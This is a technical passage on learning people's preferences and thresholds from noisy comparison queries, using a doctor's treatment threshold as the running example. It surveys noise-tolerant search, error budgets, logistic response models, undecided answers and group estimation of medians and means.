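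Jamieson and Nowak use the same principle to rank items. To decide whether someone prefers A to B, they ask about other items that probably rank between the two. Each such item C counts as a vote only if the answers about A and C and about C and B imply the same order for A and B. If there are too few suitable items, the procedure skips either A or B. They tried it on people's judgments of the similarity between 100 audio signals. Using a two-dimensional map of the signals, the procedure needed about 15% of the comparisons and disagreed with the human judgments on 31% of pairs. Rankings read directly from the map, which Jamieson and Nowak had fitted to all the judgments, disagreed on 23%.

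#### Noise in known places

Jia, Navidi and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree and Adaptive Submodular Ranking with Noisy Outcomes*, prove guarantees for a kind of persistent noise, where repeating a query always gives the same answer. For each query and each possible rule, the questioner knows in advance whether the answer is certain or random, with either answer equally likely.

For example, suppose c is 10%, 30% or 50%, and the doctor's answer is a coin toss of this kind whenever x is within five points of c. A yes at 12% rules out 30% and 50%, but a no rules out nothing, because a doctor with a threshold of 10% could also give it. At 20%, the answer is not random under any of the three thresholds, so it settles whether c is 10%.

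Finding the best sequence of queries is computationally hard even without noise, so the guarantees compare a procedure's average number of queries with the lowest possible average. With m possible rules and few coin tosses, Jia and colleagues' algorithm stays within a factor of order log m, which is essentially the best any fast algorithm can achieve. The factor grows as coin tosses become more common, but returns to order log m when they are so common that each query has a fixed answer for at most about √m of the rules. The algorithm for that case may name the wrong rule, with probability at most 1/m. In tests on synthetic data and on identifying toxic chemicals, the adaptive procedures typically came within 20% of the information-theoretic minimum.

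These guarantees don't cover a doctor who gets each query wrong with probability 0.2. They require that for every pair of rules, there is a query whose answer is certain under each rule and differs between the two. If every answer might be wrong, no such query exists and no answer can eliminate any rule. Jia and colleagues extend their method to rules that no query separates with certainty, but the questioner may then end up with several candidates instead of one.

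#### A budget of errors

A third approach, suited to errors that could occur anywhere, is to keep every candidate that contradicts at most k answers. In the earlier bisection that began with a wrong "no" at 0.5, the true threshold of 0.1 contradicts only that first answer. With k = 1, it and every other threshold up to 0.5 remain candidates, so the questioner can see that the search isn't finished.

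*Robust Best Point Selection under Unreliable User Feedback* (Chen and Wong, 2024) applies this idea to someone choosing among many items, such as cars or holiday rentals. The respondent gives unknown weights to attributes such as price and quality, and compares two items at a time. Each answer divides the possible weights into those that agree with it and those that contradict it. The method keeps all weights that contradict at most k answers and discards an item once none of those weights would make it the best. When at most s items remain, it returns them all.

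Chen and Wong set k to (s − 1)/2, rounded down, so a list of five items allows for two errors. With this k, the questioner can always reach a list of the required length, though in the worst case they must ask about every pair. If the respondent has compared every pair among S remaining items, there have been S(S − 1)/2 comparisons, each with one loser. No remaining item can have lost more than k times, so S(S − 1)/2 is at most kS, and S is at most 2k + 1, which is no more than s.

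Chen and Wong guarantee that a list of ten items will include the best item with a probability of at least 82%, given 20 questions and an error rate of at most 5%. They call this bound loose. The chance of no more than four errors in 20 answers is 99.7%, and their experiments with lists of ten succeeded at least 99% of the time. With an error rate of 20%, the chance of no more than four errors falls to 63%, and the respondent would have to accept a much longer list.

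One of their algorithms looks for cycles in the respondent's preferences. Every cycle contains at least one error, so if two cycles have no comparison in common, the respondent has made at least two errors. For n candidate items, the algorithm needs on the order of s/r + n questions on average, and Chen and Wong prove that no strategy can improve on that order in the worst case.

They also tested the approach on 25 people choosing among 1,000 Airbnb rentals. The final list of five included the participant's favourite more than 90% of the time, usually after 12 or 13 questions. They estimated that participants made 16 errors in 272 answers, or about 6%. When every method had to stop after ten questions, two methods with less protection against errors did better, because the more cautious method still had too many candidates and had to pick five at random.

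A second study tested for a persistent error by showing each rental's original price and discount instead of its final price. Of the 21 people who turned out to care about the final price, seven found that the rental they had picked cost more than they expected. This is a problem for the guarantee, which assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. Someone who overestimates discounts will probably make the same mistake on every pair in which one rental has a large discount, and could use up the allowed errors in a few questions.

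### Several unknown weights

A threshold is one number, but many preferences involve several. An emergency department might give separate weights to missed heart attacks, needless treatments and waiting time. Only the relative sizes of the three weights affect its choices, so there are two unknowns.

The questioner can find each ratio with a separate bisection. Suppose protocol A misses one fewer heart attack than protocol B, but B gives five fewer needless treatments. A doctor who chooses A minds a missed heart attack more than five needless treatments. If the doctor switches to B when it gives ten fewer needless treatments, the ratio is between five and ten. For the doctor in the running example, it is nine. A second series of comparisons can weigh missed heart attacks against waiting time.

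Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, work out this approach for any number of weights. With m weights and no errors, it takes on the order of m log(√m/ε) queries to get within distance ε of the true weights. If answers are noisy, they repeat each query and take a majority vote. In their model, errors are more common when the options are nearly equal, so a close vote means the query is already near the right ratio and the search for that weight can stop. With a fixed flip rate, a close vote happens only by chance, so the search should not stop there.

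The questioner also has to be free to choose the comparisons. Ge and colleagues show that even error-free answers reveal nothing about the weights if one option in every pair is better in all respects.

The Bayesian method also works for several weights. The questioner assigns a probability to each possible set of weights, asks the query that divides the total probability most evenly, and reweights by 1 − r and r as before. This is the idea behind noisy generalized binary search. Gretta and Price credit Nowak with extending the fixed-noise search in 2009 to general classes of hypotheses. If some query always splits the probability evenly, a second unknown with 100 possible values adds 6.64 bits, or about 24 queries at r = 0.2.

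With a single threshold, some query always comes close to an even split once the locations are fine enough, but with several weights and a limited stock of comparisons, there may be no such query. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show that generalized binary search can do very badly in that case. They represent noise by adding hypotheses. If exactly one of N answers is wrong, each set of weights becomes N "noisy" copies, one for each answer that could be wrong. A search that chooses queries to eliminate as many copies as possible may spend most of them finding the error instead of the weights. In an extreme example with n hypotheses, one query is enough, but the search takes n/2 on average.

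Their alternative, EC², considers only pairs of hypotheses that differ in what the questioner wants to know. It picks the query expected to break up the most such pairs, weighted by probability. Golovin and colleagues proved that its cost stays within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, but Jia and colleagues report that the proof relied on a flawed claim. Esfandiari and colleagues later proved a somewhat weaker bound.

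Another option is to treat each answer as a constraint on the weights, which avoids assigning a probability to every possibility. But a few wrong answers can leave no weights that satisfy all the constraints. *IncVNM* (2026), a recommender system that learns a utility function over several rounds, therefore penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. The penalty is larger when the two products seem, from earlier rounds, to differ clearly in value.

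*Optimizing Algorithms From Pairwise User Preferences* (2023) describes a search that sorts candidate settings by pairwise comparisons and works without being given the flip rate. In simulations on four difficult test functions, it converged exponentially fast at a wide range of flip rates below one half. The largest errors often came from the last step, a noisy sort of the best candidates from each round.

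Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, prove a majority-voting result that applies to almost any procedure. In their setting, a developer has several versions of a chatbot and picks one at random for each conversation. A respondent, such as a regulator or customer, says only whether a proposed mixture of versions is acceptable. The acceptable mixtures lie on one side of an unknown boundary, which bisection can locate. Teh and Goldberg also combine the boundaries of many respondents, but their result on noise applies equally to a single respondent.

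Take any procedure that needs at most L queries when the answers are exact. If each answer, repeats included, flips independently with a probability of at most r < 0.5, the questioner asks each query an odd number of times, at least

2 ln(L/δ) / (1 − 2r)²,

and uses the majority answer. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every majority is correct and the procedure runs exactly as it would without errors. The proof is short. By a standard inequality, a majority of k answers is wrong with a probability of at most exp(−k(1 − 2r)²/2). The formula makes this no more than δ/L for each query, and over L queries the chances add up to at most δ. The result doesn't cover strategic answers, or errors that are correlated near the boundary.

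The formula is conservative because it has to work for every procedure. For the seven-step bisection, it requires 29 repeats per query, although 13 are enough. The difference matters more in larger problems. In Teh and Goldberg's simulations with ten alternatives, 109 exact answers locate one respondent's boundary. With r = 0.2 and δ = 5%, the formula requires 43 repeats of each query, or 4,687 queries in total. An exact calculation reduces this to 25 repeats and 2,725 queries, and stopping each vote at a lead of six reduces the average to about 1,090. Automated tests could answer that many, but Teh and Goldberg consider exact answers most realistic for such tests. Human reviewers are the most likely to need the correction, but few would answer a thousand questions.

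## When errors are more likely on close choices

Most people's errors are spread less evenly across questions than random flips would be. Participants in the kidney studies, for example, were much less consistent on the divisive comparisons than on the easy ones. Bisection works poorly with such respondents because its queries close in on the threshold, where the doctor is least sure.

Suppose the doctor says yes half the time when the risk is 10%, and the odds of a yes grow by a factor of about 2.7 with each additional percentage point of risk. The doctor then says yes 27% of the time at 9% and 73% of the time at 11%. The table applies this curve to the seven queries of the original bisection search.

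| Query | x | Difference in expected cost | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.5 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.09375 | 0.0625 | 35% |
| 6 | 0.109375 | 0.09375 | 28% |
| 7 | 0.1015625 | 0.015625 | 46% |

The probability that all seven answers are right is 23%, about the same as with random flips at r = 0.2, but the errors do much less damage. With random flips, one search in five goes wrong at the first query and ends above 50%. When errors are more likely on close choices, 90% of searches end between 6.25% and 12.5%, and nearly all end within five points of the truth. The early answers are reliable, so the search finds the rough location, but it loses precision because the late answers are not much better than coin tosses.

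### Two models of a close choice

The table uses the logistic model, in which the chance of choosing the better option is

1 / (1 + exp(−β·D)).

D is the difference in value between the two options, measured here in expected cost, and β sets how quickly errors disappear as D grows. The table uses β = 10, and at D = 0 the formula gives one half. For comparisons between two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, a common starting point for learning from human preferences. Ge and colleagues prove results for a wider family of smooth curves, including the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic.

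The other model is the sharp margin of Hiranandani and colleagues. Any answer is possible when the options differ in value by less than a fixed band, ε_Ω, and all other answers are right. In the earlier example, with a band of 0.2, the unreliable range is from 8% to 12%.

| Patient's risk x | Smooth model: chance of a yes | Band model: answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | no |
| 8% | 12% | no |
| 9% | 27% | yes or no |
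| 10% | 50% | yes or no |
| 11% | 73% | yes or no |
| 12% | 88% | yes |
| 15% | 99.3% | yes |

Both models make errors more likely near the threshold, but they differ in whether repeating a question helps. Under the smooth model, the doctor is more likely to say no than yes to a 9% patient, so enough independent repeats will show that 9% is below the threshold. Under the band model, the doctor might say yes to a 9% patient every time, in which case repeating the question doesn't help and the error in the estimated threshold can't be reduced below a certain level.

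Even without a floor, precision takes far more queries than it does with random flips. A fixed flip rate makes the chance of a yes jump from r to 1 − r at c, and the questioner only has to find the jump. On a smooth curve, the chance of a yes barely changes from just below c to just above it. If the questioner knows the exact shape of the curve and places every query close to c, the standard error after N answers is still about 2/√N percentage points. Getting within one point with 95% confidence takes about 15 answers, within half a point about 61, and within a tenth of a point about 1,500. Halving ε quadruples the number of queries, whereas with random flips at r = 0.2 it added fewer than four queries.

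When errors follow a known curve, noisy answers can be more informative than perfect ones, as Ge and colleagues point out. A doctor who follows the logistic curve and picks protocol A over protocol B 73% of the time reveals how much better A is, because only one value of β·D gives 73%, whereas a doctor who never errs reveals only which is better. The frequencies give some information about the weights even when one option in every pair is better in all respects, a case in which perfect answers are useless. If the assumed curve is right and the comparisons are varied enough, the error in the estimated weights shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

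### Comparing two diagnostic programs

Hiranandani and colleagues introduced the band as part of metric elicitation, their method of working out how someone would score a diagnostic program from comparisons between two such programs. Let TP be the share of all patients whom a program correctly diagnoses as ill, and TN the share whom it correctly clears. The respondent's score for a program is

m1·TP + m0·TN,

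and the questioner wants the two weights. Only their ratio affects the choices, so the method scales them to satisfy m1² + m0² = 1, which leaves a single unknown, the angle whose cosine is m1 and whose sine is m0.

For any pair of weights, the best program diagnoses illness whenever the patient's probability of illness is at least m0/(m1 + m0), which is the threshold c. The doctor who minds a missed heart attack nine times as much as a needless treatment has weights m1 and m0 in the ratio 9 to 1, so c = 0.1 and the angle is about 6°.

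Among programs of this kind, the respondent's score rises to a single peak as the threshold increases and then falls. The search finds this peak.

1. Mark five equally spaced angles across the current range, which starts as 0° to 90°.
2. Build the best program for each angle.
3. Ask the respondent to compare each program with its neighbour, which takes four comparisons.
4. Keep the half of the range that contains the peak, and repeat.

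Narrowing the range to 0.02 radians, or about 1°, takes seven rounds and 28 comparisons.

These comparisons become close much sooner than questions about single patients. Suppose patients' risks are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and compare the doctor's ideal program with one that has a threshold of 12%. The programs treat only 2% of patients differently. The doctor's average loss for those patients is 0.1, so the average loss across all patients is 0.002. A question about a single patient with a 12% risk involves a difference of 0.2, a hundred times as large.

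In general, moving the threshold by a distance d changes the decision for a share of patients proportional to d, at an average loss that is also proportional to d. The total loss therefore grows with d². If the respondent can't reliably detect losses below ε_Ω, a threshold can be wrong by an amount proportional to √ε_Ω and still pass for the best one. This is the source of the square root in the error bound. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that neither estimated weight is off by more than

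√2·ε + (2/k0)·√(2·k1·ε_Ω).

The first term shrinks with more queries. In it, ε is the width of the remaining range of angles when the search stops. The second term, the error floor, depends on the band ε_Ω and on how many patients have risks near the best threshold. On either side of that threshold, the share of patients within a small distance ν is at least k0·ν and at most k1·ν. When k0 is small, changing the threshold affects few patients, so the respondent has little basis for choosing and the floor rises. When risks are spread evenly, k0 and k1 are both 1.

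With k0 = k1 = 1, a band of 0.0002 leaves a floor of 0.04, or an error of 2.8 percentage points in the threshold, and a band of 0.01 leaves a floor of about 0.28, or 20 points. A doctor whose true threshold is 10% could appear to have one of 30%, just because they can't reliably distinguish programs whose scores differ by 0.01. Halving the floor would require a respondent whose band is a quarter as wide. The bound is somewhat pessimistic, since an exact calculation for this doctor and evenly spread risks gives about 13 points instead of 20.

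Wrong answers inside the band don't move the search far from the peak. If a wrong answer shifts the range away from the peak, later queries fall outside the band, where the answers are correct and move the range back towards the peak.

Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method on simulated respondents. On synthetic data, with a tolerance of 0.02 radians, it recovered eight pairs of weights to within 0.01. They then tried to recover 28 pairs of weights from each of two real datasets, a breast cancer set with 569 cases and MAGIC with 19,020. The table shows how often the method missed the true weights by more than the tolerance. The ranges cover two settings of the statistical model that estimated each case's risk.

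| Tolerance (radians) | Failures, MAGIC | Failures, breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 54–57% | 79% |
| 0.05 | 14–36% | 43–64% |
| 0.08 | 7–14% | 21–57% |
| 0.11 | 0–7% | 7–43% |

When the threshold is low, the loosest tolerance allows a wide range of estimates. For the doctor with a threshold of 10%, an error of up to 0.11 radians allows any estimate from almost 0 to 18%, while an error of up to 0.02 radians allows 8.3% to 11.6%.

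The failures occurred because the limited number of cases allowed only some combinations of TP and TN, and the search got stuck at the nearest available one. Close-choice errors weren't the cause, since the simulated respondents always answered according to their true weights. The experiments therefore support the search procedure but don't test the error floor.

Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, then tested the method with real people. Users of a web interface compared programs for diagnosing cancer, shown as diagrams of their correct and incorrect decisions. The study was preliminary and partly meant to learn how best to display such results. Hiranandani reports that the method effectively recovered the users' preferred scoring. Success is harder to judge with real users than with simulated ones, because the experimenter chooses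 the simulated users' true weights.

### Searching when the curve is unknown

A questioner who doesn't know the shape of the doctor's response curve may still be confident that the chance of a yes rises with x. Karp and Kleinberg studied search under this assumption in 2007, and Gretta and Price later reduced the number of queries needed. The questioner chooses a target probability τ and a margin γ, then looks for a value of x at which the chance of a yes is within γ of τ. To find one doctor's threshold, the questioner sets τ to one half. Other problems need other targets, and the same search can also find the risk at which a given share of a group says yes.

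The margin makes the task feasible. Separating 10% from 10.1% would take many questions if the doctor is almost equally likely to say yes to both, so the search accepts either. In the running example, the chance of a yes stays within 0.23 of one half from 9% to 11%, so setting γ to 0.23 means finding c to within one percentage point.

Gretta and Price's algorithm begins with the Bayesian search used for random flips, which queries the median and updates the probabilities as if every answer were correct with probability ½ + γ. (For targets other than one half, the query point and the update are slightly different.) Picking the location that ends up with the highest probability works for random flips but not here. If the chance of a yes is close to one half at many neighbouring locations, the search wanders among them and no single one builds up enough probability.

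The algorithm instead uses the list of locations the search has visited. Querying an unacceptable location raises, on average, the probability of the true crossing point, while querying an acceptable one may lower it, but only by a limited amount. Since a probability can't rise above 1, a certain share of the visits must be to acceptable locations. The algorithm sorts the list, takes evenly spaced entries from it, runs a second, much smaller search among them, and checks the result with repeated queries.

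For n locations, the main part of the cost is about

2τ(1 − τ)·ln n / γ²

queries. With τ = ½, n = 100 and γ = 0.23, this comes to about 43. Locating c to within half a point requires 200 locations and a γ of about 0.12, which raises the cost to about 177, again roughly four times as many. These figures are higher than the 15 and 61 given earlier because this questioner has to find the right neighbourhood first and doesn't know the curve.

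The formula leaves out smaller terms, which matter when n is modest. In simulations with γ = 0.1, Gretta and Price's algorithm did better than plain repetition only above about 1,000 locations. Karp and Kleinberg's two algorithms did worse. One of them needed over 2.9 million queries for 1,000 locations, while the other methods needed fewer than 6,000. Gretta and Price estimate that even the better of the two would outperform plain repetition only when the number of locations had about a hundred billion digits.

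A questioner looking for a whole percentage can therefore use bisection with repeated queries. Suppose each vote continues until one answer leads by four, as in the search with random flips. If every vote is correct, the seven steps take about 52 queries on average, with 35 of them in the last three steps. Votes near the threshold are sometimes wrong. The vote at the seventh step is wrong 35% of the time, but this moves the estimate by less than a point. More than 99.9% of searches end within 1.5 points of the true threshold.

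The long votes at the end are mostly wasted, and the questioner can avoid them by stopping at the first close vote, as Ge and colleagues do. They ask each question a fixed number of times and call the vote close if the share of yeses is within γ/2 of one half, where γ is the margin at the edge of the desired accuracy. For the doctor, with a tolerance of one point, any share between about 38% and 62% would end the search. The number of repeats needed grows with 1/γ².

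### Choosing easier questions

Avoiding the hardest questions also reduces errors, but those questions are often the most useful. On the logistic curve, the information an answer carries about the threshold c is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a yes. A query one point from the threshold carries 79% as much information as one exactly at it, a query two points away 42%, and a query five points away less than 3%. Moving slightly away from the threshold therefore loses little information. Moving far enough to make errors rare loses nearly all of it, because a doctor would give the same answer whether their threshold was 9% or 11%.

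If the respondent fits the band model, however, answers inside the band may be meaningless, and the useful queries are the ones just outside it.

A close question is useless for learning a doctor's priorities if doctors with quite different priorities would also find it close. Suppose protocols A and B are nearly identical, so that over a year A misses one fewer heart attack and gives five more needless treatments among many thousands of patients. The doctor may have no clear preference, and neither would a doctor with quite different priorities. Now suppose A misses 100 fewer heart attacks and gives 900 more needless treatments. This comparison is worth asking about because, although it is also a tie for someone who minds a missed heart attack nine times as much as a needless treatment, doctors who put the ratio at five or at fifteen would have clear and opposite preferences.

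Ge and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed to predict a respondent's true preferences can grow exponentially with the required accuracy if someone other than the questioner chooses the comparisons and supplies only pairs of nearly identical options. Every answer is then close to a coin toss, whatever the respondent's weights are. A questioner who chooses the comparisons can avoid this by making the options differ as much as possible while keeping the trade-off the same. In the first comparison, the doctor prefers A by 9 − 5 = 4 units. If A instead meant 100 fewer missed heart attacks and 500 more needless treatments, the doctor would prefer it by 400 units, and errors would almost disappear under the logistic model.

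How well this works on people depends on how they perceive large numbers. If a doctor compares the two sides by their ratio, 100 against 500 may feel as close as 1 against 5. The numbers also have to be realistic, and no hospital has a protocol that prevents a million heart attacks.

### Letting people say they are undecided

A doctor with a band from 8% to 12% is a problem mainly because the questioner accepts only a yes or a no. Suppose the doctor may also say "I can't decide", and does so exactly when the patient is inside the band. Bisection begins as before, with a yes at 50%, 25% and 12.5% and a no at 6.25%. At 9.4% the doctor is undecided. The questioner now searches for the two edges of the band, one between 6.25% and 9.4% and the other between 9.4% and 12.5%. Two more queries on each side place the edges at about 8.2% and 12.1%. Their midpoint is 10.2%, so nine queries have located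 c to within half a point. More queries would bring the estimate as close to c as desired, as long as the band is symmetrical around c.

Flanigan and Si study this idea for preferences that involve several priorities. In their model, each priority has a weight, and each option in a comparison has its own total of evidence. Suppose a doctor gives missed heart attacks a weight of 0.6 and waiting times a weight of 0.4. On scales from 0 to 1, protocol A is better by 0.5 on heart attacks and protocol B is better by 0.7 on waiting times. The evidence is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for A and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for B, so the doctor is conflicted because both options have a strong case. If the protocols differed by only 0.05 and 0.07, the evidence would be 0.030 and 0.028, and the doctor would be indifferent because so little is at stake.

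The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the total evidence for each option, so it treats both indifference and conflict as nearly even choices. Flanigan and Si separate them with two cutoffs. A person is indifferent if the total evidence for both options is below the first cutoff, and in conflict if the difference as a fraction of that total is below the second. Otherwise the person has a clear preference, but may still make an error in reporting it.

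There is some evidence that people do experience these states. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney allocation decisions. Of the 20, 18 showed at least one sign of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or saying that the choice was hard. After choosing between two patients, one participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si also cite kidney allocation experiments in which participants often chose to remain undecided when given that option.

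#### What a forced answer costs

To measure the effect of forcing a choice, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing among five candidates described by five features. The questioner assumed the Bradley–Terry model, selected informative comparisons, and continued until the estimated weights stopped changing much. With both cutoffs at 0.25, the simulated person was undecided fairly often and had to answer anyway. Each result is an average over 40 randomly drawn sets of true weights. Losses are percentages of the gap in value between the best and worst available candidates.

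| What an undecided person does | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important priority that clearly favours one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

On average, the learned rules led to choices nearly as good as those from the true rules. The estimated weights were much less accurate, off by 14–24% of the largest possible error. When the person followed their most important priority, the method gave that priority too much weight in 38 of the 40 runs. When the person favoured candidates like themselves, the method learned that bias as if it were a considered view.

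Whether these losses matter depends on what the weights are for. A hospital that uses them to make many routine choices would lose little on average, though some individual decisions could be bad. If it published them as a statement of what its doctors value, the statement would be wrong.

#### What an undecided answer adds

Flanigan and Si then allowed the simulated people to report indecision and compared three methods. The first used these reports as evidence about the weights. The second discarded every undecided answer. The third received forced answers that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which is the best case for forced choice. The results below are for cutoffs of 0.4. The reported error is the sum of the errors in the five weights and is at most 2.

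| Method | Error after 100 queries | Average loss after 25 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Uses undecided answers | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Ideal forced answers | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discards undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The method that used undecided answers got the error below 0.05 after about 25 queries. With forced answers, the error was still 0.16 after 100 queries, so reaching 0.05 would take at least 75 more queries than with the other method. If the error kept shrinking with the square root of the number of queries, it would take about 1,000 to reach 0.05. Few people would answer that many, but it is reasonable to ask for 25.

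An undecided answer is so informative because it shows that the two sides are close or that neither matters much, whereas a yes shows only that one option is better, not by how much. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference barely changed the speed of learning. The questioner also didn't need to know the cutoffs in advance, since a method that estimated them along with the weights was about as fast.

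Discarding undecided answers removes the cases closest to the threshold. For the doctor with a band from 8% to 12%, the remaining answers could never narrow c any further than that range. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, the problem grew with the amount of indecision. At cutoffs of 0.6, the method that discarded undecided answers still had an error of 0.62 after 100 queries, compared with 0.012 for the method that used them.

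Forced answers did better only when the cutoffs were so high that the person was undecided about most comparisons. That result depends on an unlikely respondent, who is undecided about almost everything but still gives answers that follow the Bradley–Terry curve when pressed.

The simulations also favor undecided answers by assuming that people report indecision accurately, apart from some noise. A tired doctor might choose "I can't decide" to avoid thinking, and the method would treat this as evidence that the two options were nearly balanced. The saving may also be smaller if the questioner can't choose the comparisons, because random comparisons may produce undecided answers where they are less useful. A trial with real respondents could include some obvious cases, where frequent indecision would suggest a lack of effort.

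An extra answer also doesn't help when the question leaves out something the person needs to know. Suppose a manager wants to divide two beds between wards A and B, with a very slight preference for A. When asked about each bed separately, the manager leans towards A both times. Flanigan and Si show that a method that treats each question separately will conclude that A should get both beds. If the lean is small enough, this is nearly the worst possible outcome by the manager's own standards. They suggest first asking people to describe their priorities in words, then using those descriptions to interpret the comparisons, but they have not yet tested this on people.

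## When each answer comes from a different member of a group

A hospital that wants a single treatment threshold could ask many doctors, but few of them will answer a long list of questions. Suppose it asks each doctor only one. Each doctor has a fixed threshold and makes no errors, but the thresholds differ. A doctor says yes to treating a patient with risk x if their threshold is x or lower, so the chance that a randomly chosen doctor says yes is the share of doctors with thresholds up to x. This share, F(x), is both the distribution function of the thresholds and the group's response curve. The curve slopes because of disagreement among the doctors rather than inconsistency in any one doctor's answers.

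Suppose 60% of the doctors have a threshold of 0.2 and the other 40% have a threshold of 0.7. Nobody treats patients below 20%, 60% of the doctors treat those between 20% and 70%, and everyone treats patients at 70% or above. The group has no single c, so the questioner has to choose a summary. The median threshold is 0.2, because more than half of the doctors hold it. The mean is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4, which no doctor holds.

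### Searching for the median

If the questioner runs an ordinary bisection search with a new doctor for each query, the first doctor has a 40% chance of saying no at 0.5, which would permanently rule out the median. That answer is honest, but it affects the search just as an error would, so the questioner again needs a search that tolerates noise.

The search that Gretta and Price designed for an unknown response curve suits this problem, because F(x) never falls as x rises. It finds the median when the target is one half. One of their examples is the LD50, the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. The experimenter needs to know only whether each individual survived the dose it received, not what its lethal dose is.

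With 100 possible locations and a margin γ of 0.1, the main term in the number of answers needed is about 230, with each answer coming from a different doctor. The margin is now a share of the group, so the search may stop at any x where between 40% and 60% of doctors say yes. In the example, exactly 60% say yes everywhere between 0.2 and 0.7, so a margin of 0.1 is just small enough to single out 0.2. If the split were 55% to 45%, the same search could return any value from 0.2 to 0.7. The search would need a margin of 0.05 and about 920 answers to rule out the values in between.

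With a target of 75%, the search looks for another quantile, the risk at which three quarters of the doctors would treat. In this group that risk is 0.7, and finding it takes about 170 answers with a margin of 0.1.

### Estimating the mean

To estimate the mean, the questioner picks a new x for each doctor at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. A doctor with a threshold of 0.2 says no when x is below 0.2, which happens 20% of the time. A doctor with a threshold of 0.7 says no 70% of the time. Each doctor's chance of saying no therefore equals their threshold, so the expected share of "no" answers across the group is the mean threshold, 0.4. This works for any mix of thresholds between 0 and 1, and the questioner can ask everyone at the same time.

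It takes about 370 answers to get within 0.05 of the mean with 95% confidence. If the doctors could state their thresholds accurately, about 90 would be enough.

Random questions require many more answers when the thresholds lie in a small part of the range. The physicians Mittman and colleagues surveyed gave answers from 1% to 10%. If the mean is 5%, random questions between 0 and 100% take about 1,800 answers to get within one percentage point. If the questioner instead picks x between 0 and 10% and multiplies the share of noes by 0.1, about 100 answers are enough. But any physician with a threshold above 10% then counts as having one of exactly 10%.

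Lau and Scarlett (2025), in *Sequential 1-bit Mean Estimation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, address this problem for people whose values could lie almost anywhere. In their method, the questioner first searches for the median. The mean is never more than one standard deviation away from it, so the questioner then asks random questions around that point, using wider bands further out to allow for extreme values. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of answers needed grows with the desired accuracy just as it would if people reported their exact values. If the questioner has to fix all the questions in advance and the possible range is 100 times the standard deviation, the worst case takes on the order of 100 times as many answers.

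### Choosing between them

The median and the mean suit different aims. If the hospital adopts a common threshold t, a doctor whose own threshold is c disagrees with the decision for every patient whose risk lies between c and t. If patients' risks are spread evenly and the costs of the two kinds of mistake add up to 1 for every doctor, that doctor's average loss is (t − c)²/2. Setting t to the mean of the doctors' thresholds minimizes the total of these losses. In the example, the average loss is 0.03 with a common threshold of 0.4 and 0.05 with a common threshold of 0.2.

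That argument assumes that all the doctors care equally about mistakes overall. Their answers can't confirm this, because they reveal each doctor's threshold but not how much that doctor cares about mistakes overall.

The median doesn't require such a comparison. In a vote between 0.2 and any other threshold, 60% of the doctors would choose 0.2. But the median doesn't depend on how far away the minority is, so it would still be 0.2 if the other 40% wanted 0.99. It can also be unstable. If the share of doctors with a threshold of 0.2 fell from 51% to 49%, the median would jump from 0.2 to 0.7, while the mean would rise only from 0.445 to 0.455.

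Economists face the same choice in surveys that put a monetary value on public goods such as wetlands. In the most common format, each person sees one randomly assigned cost and says whether they would pay it. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, describe a consensus that this is the best format. One reason is that people have no incentive to misstate their view if they believe the survey will affect the decision and that everyone would have to pay.

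Whitehead and colleagues reanalysed 120 such data sets. The surveys averaged 433 respondents and seven different costs. In 22% of the comparisons between two costs, a larger share of people agreed to pay the higher one. This can happen by chance, since only about 70 people saw each cost. The median is the cost that half of people would agree to pay. The mean also depends on how much the keenest people would pay, but on average 23% still said yes to the highest cost. A deliberately low estimate of the mean averaged 332 across the data sets, while two other methods averaged over 1,000 (in the mixed currencies of the original studies). Thresholds for treatment can't exceed 100%, so random questions that cover the full range avoid this problem.

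A seller may want the price that earns the most, rather than either summary. If 60% of customers would pay up to 0.2 and 40% up to 0.7, a price of 0.2 earns 0.2 per person, a price of 0.4 earns 0.16 and a price of 0.7 earns 0.28. *Learning Thresholds with Latent Values and Censored Feedback* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies how to find the most rewarding threshold when each query goes to a new person. If the reward can't jump upwards as the threshold rises, halving the acceptable loss takes about eight times as many answers. Without some condition of this kind, no finite number of answers is guaranteed to be enough, because the best threshold may be a single point that can't be detected by testing nearby thresholds.

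### When the doctors also make errors

Now suppose that each doctor's answer also flips with probability r. A yes can come from a doctor who means yes and doesn't flip, or from one who means no and does. The chance of a yes is therefore

(1 − r)·F(x) + r·(1 − F(x)) = r + (1 − 2r)·F(x).

When F(x) is one half, the chance of a yes is also one half, whatever the flip rate. Random flips therefore don't move the median, although errors that mostly go in one direction would. Random flips do slow the search. With r = 0.1, the share of yeses between 0.2 and 0.7 falls from 60% to 58%, so the margin over one half shrinks from 0.1 to 0.08 and the number of answers needed rises from about 230 to about 360.

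Errors do shift estimates of other quantiles. With r = 0.1, a search for the point where 75% of answers are yes finds the 81st percentile of the thresholds. To find the 75th percentile, the questioner has to search for the point where 70% of answers are yes.

The mean moves too. The expected share of noes becomes

r + (1 − 2r)·mean,

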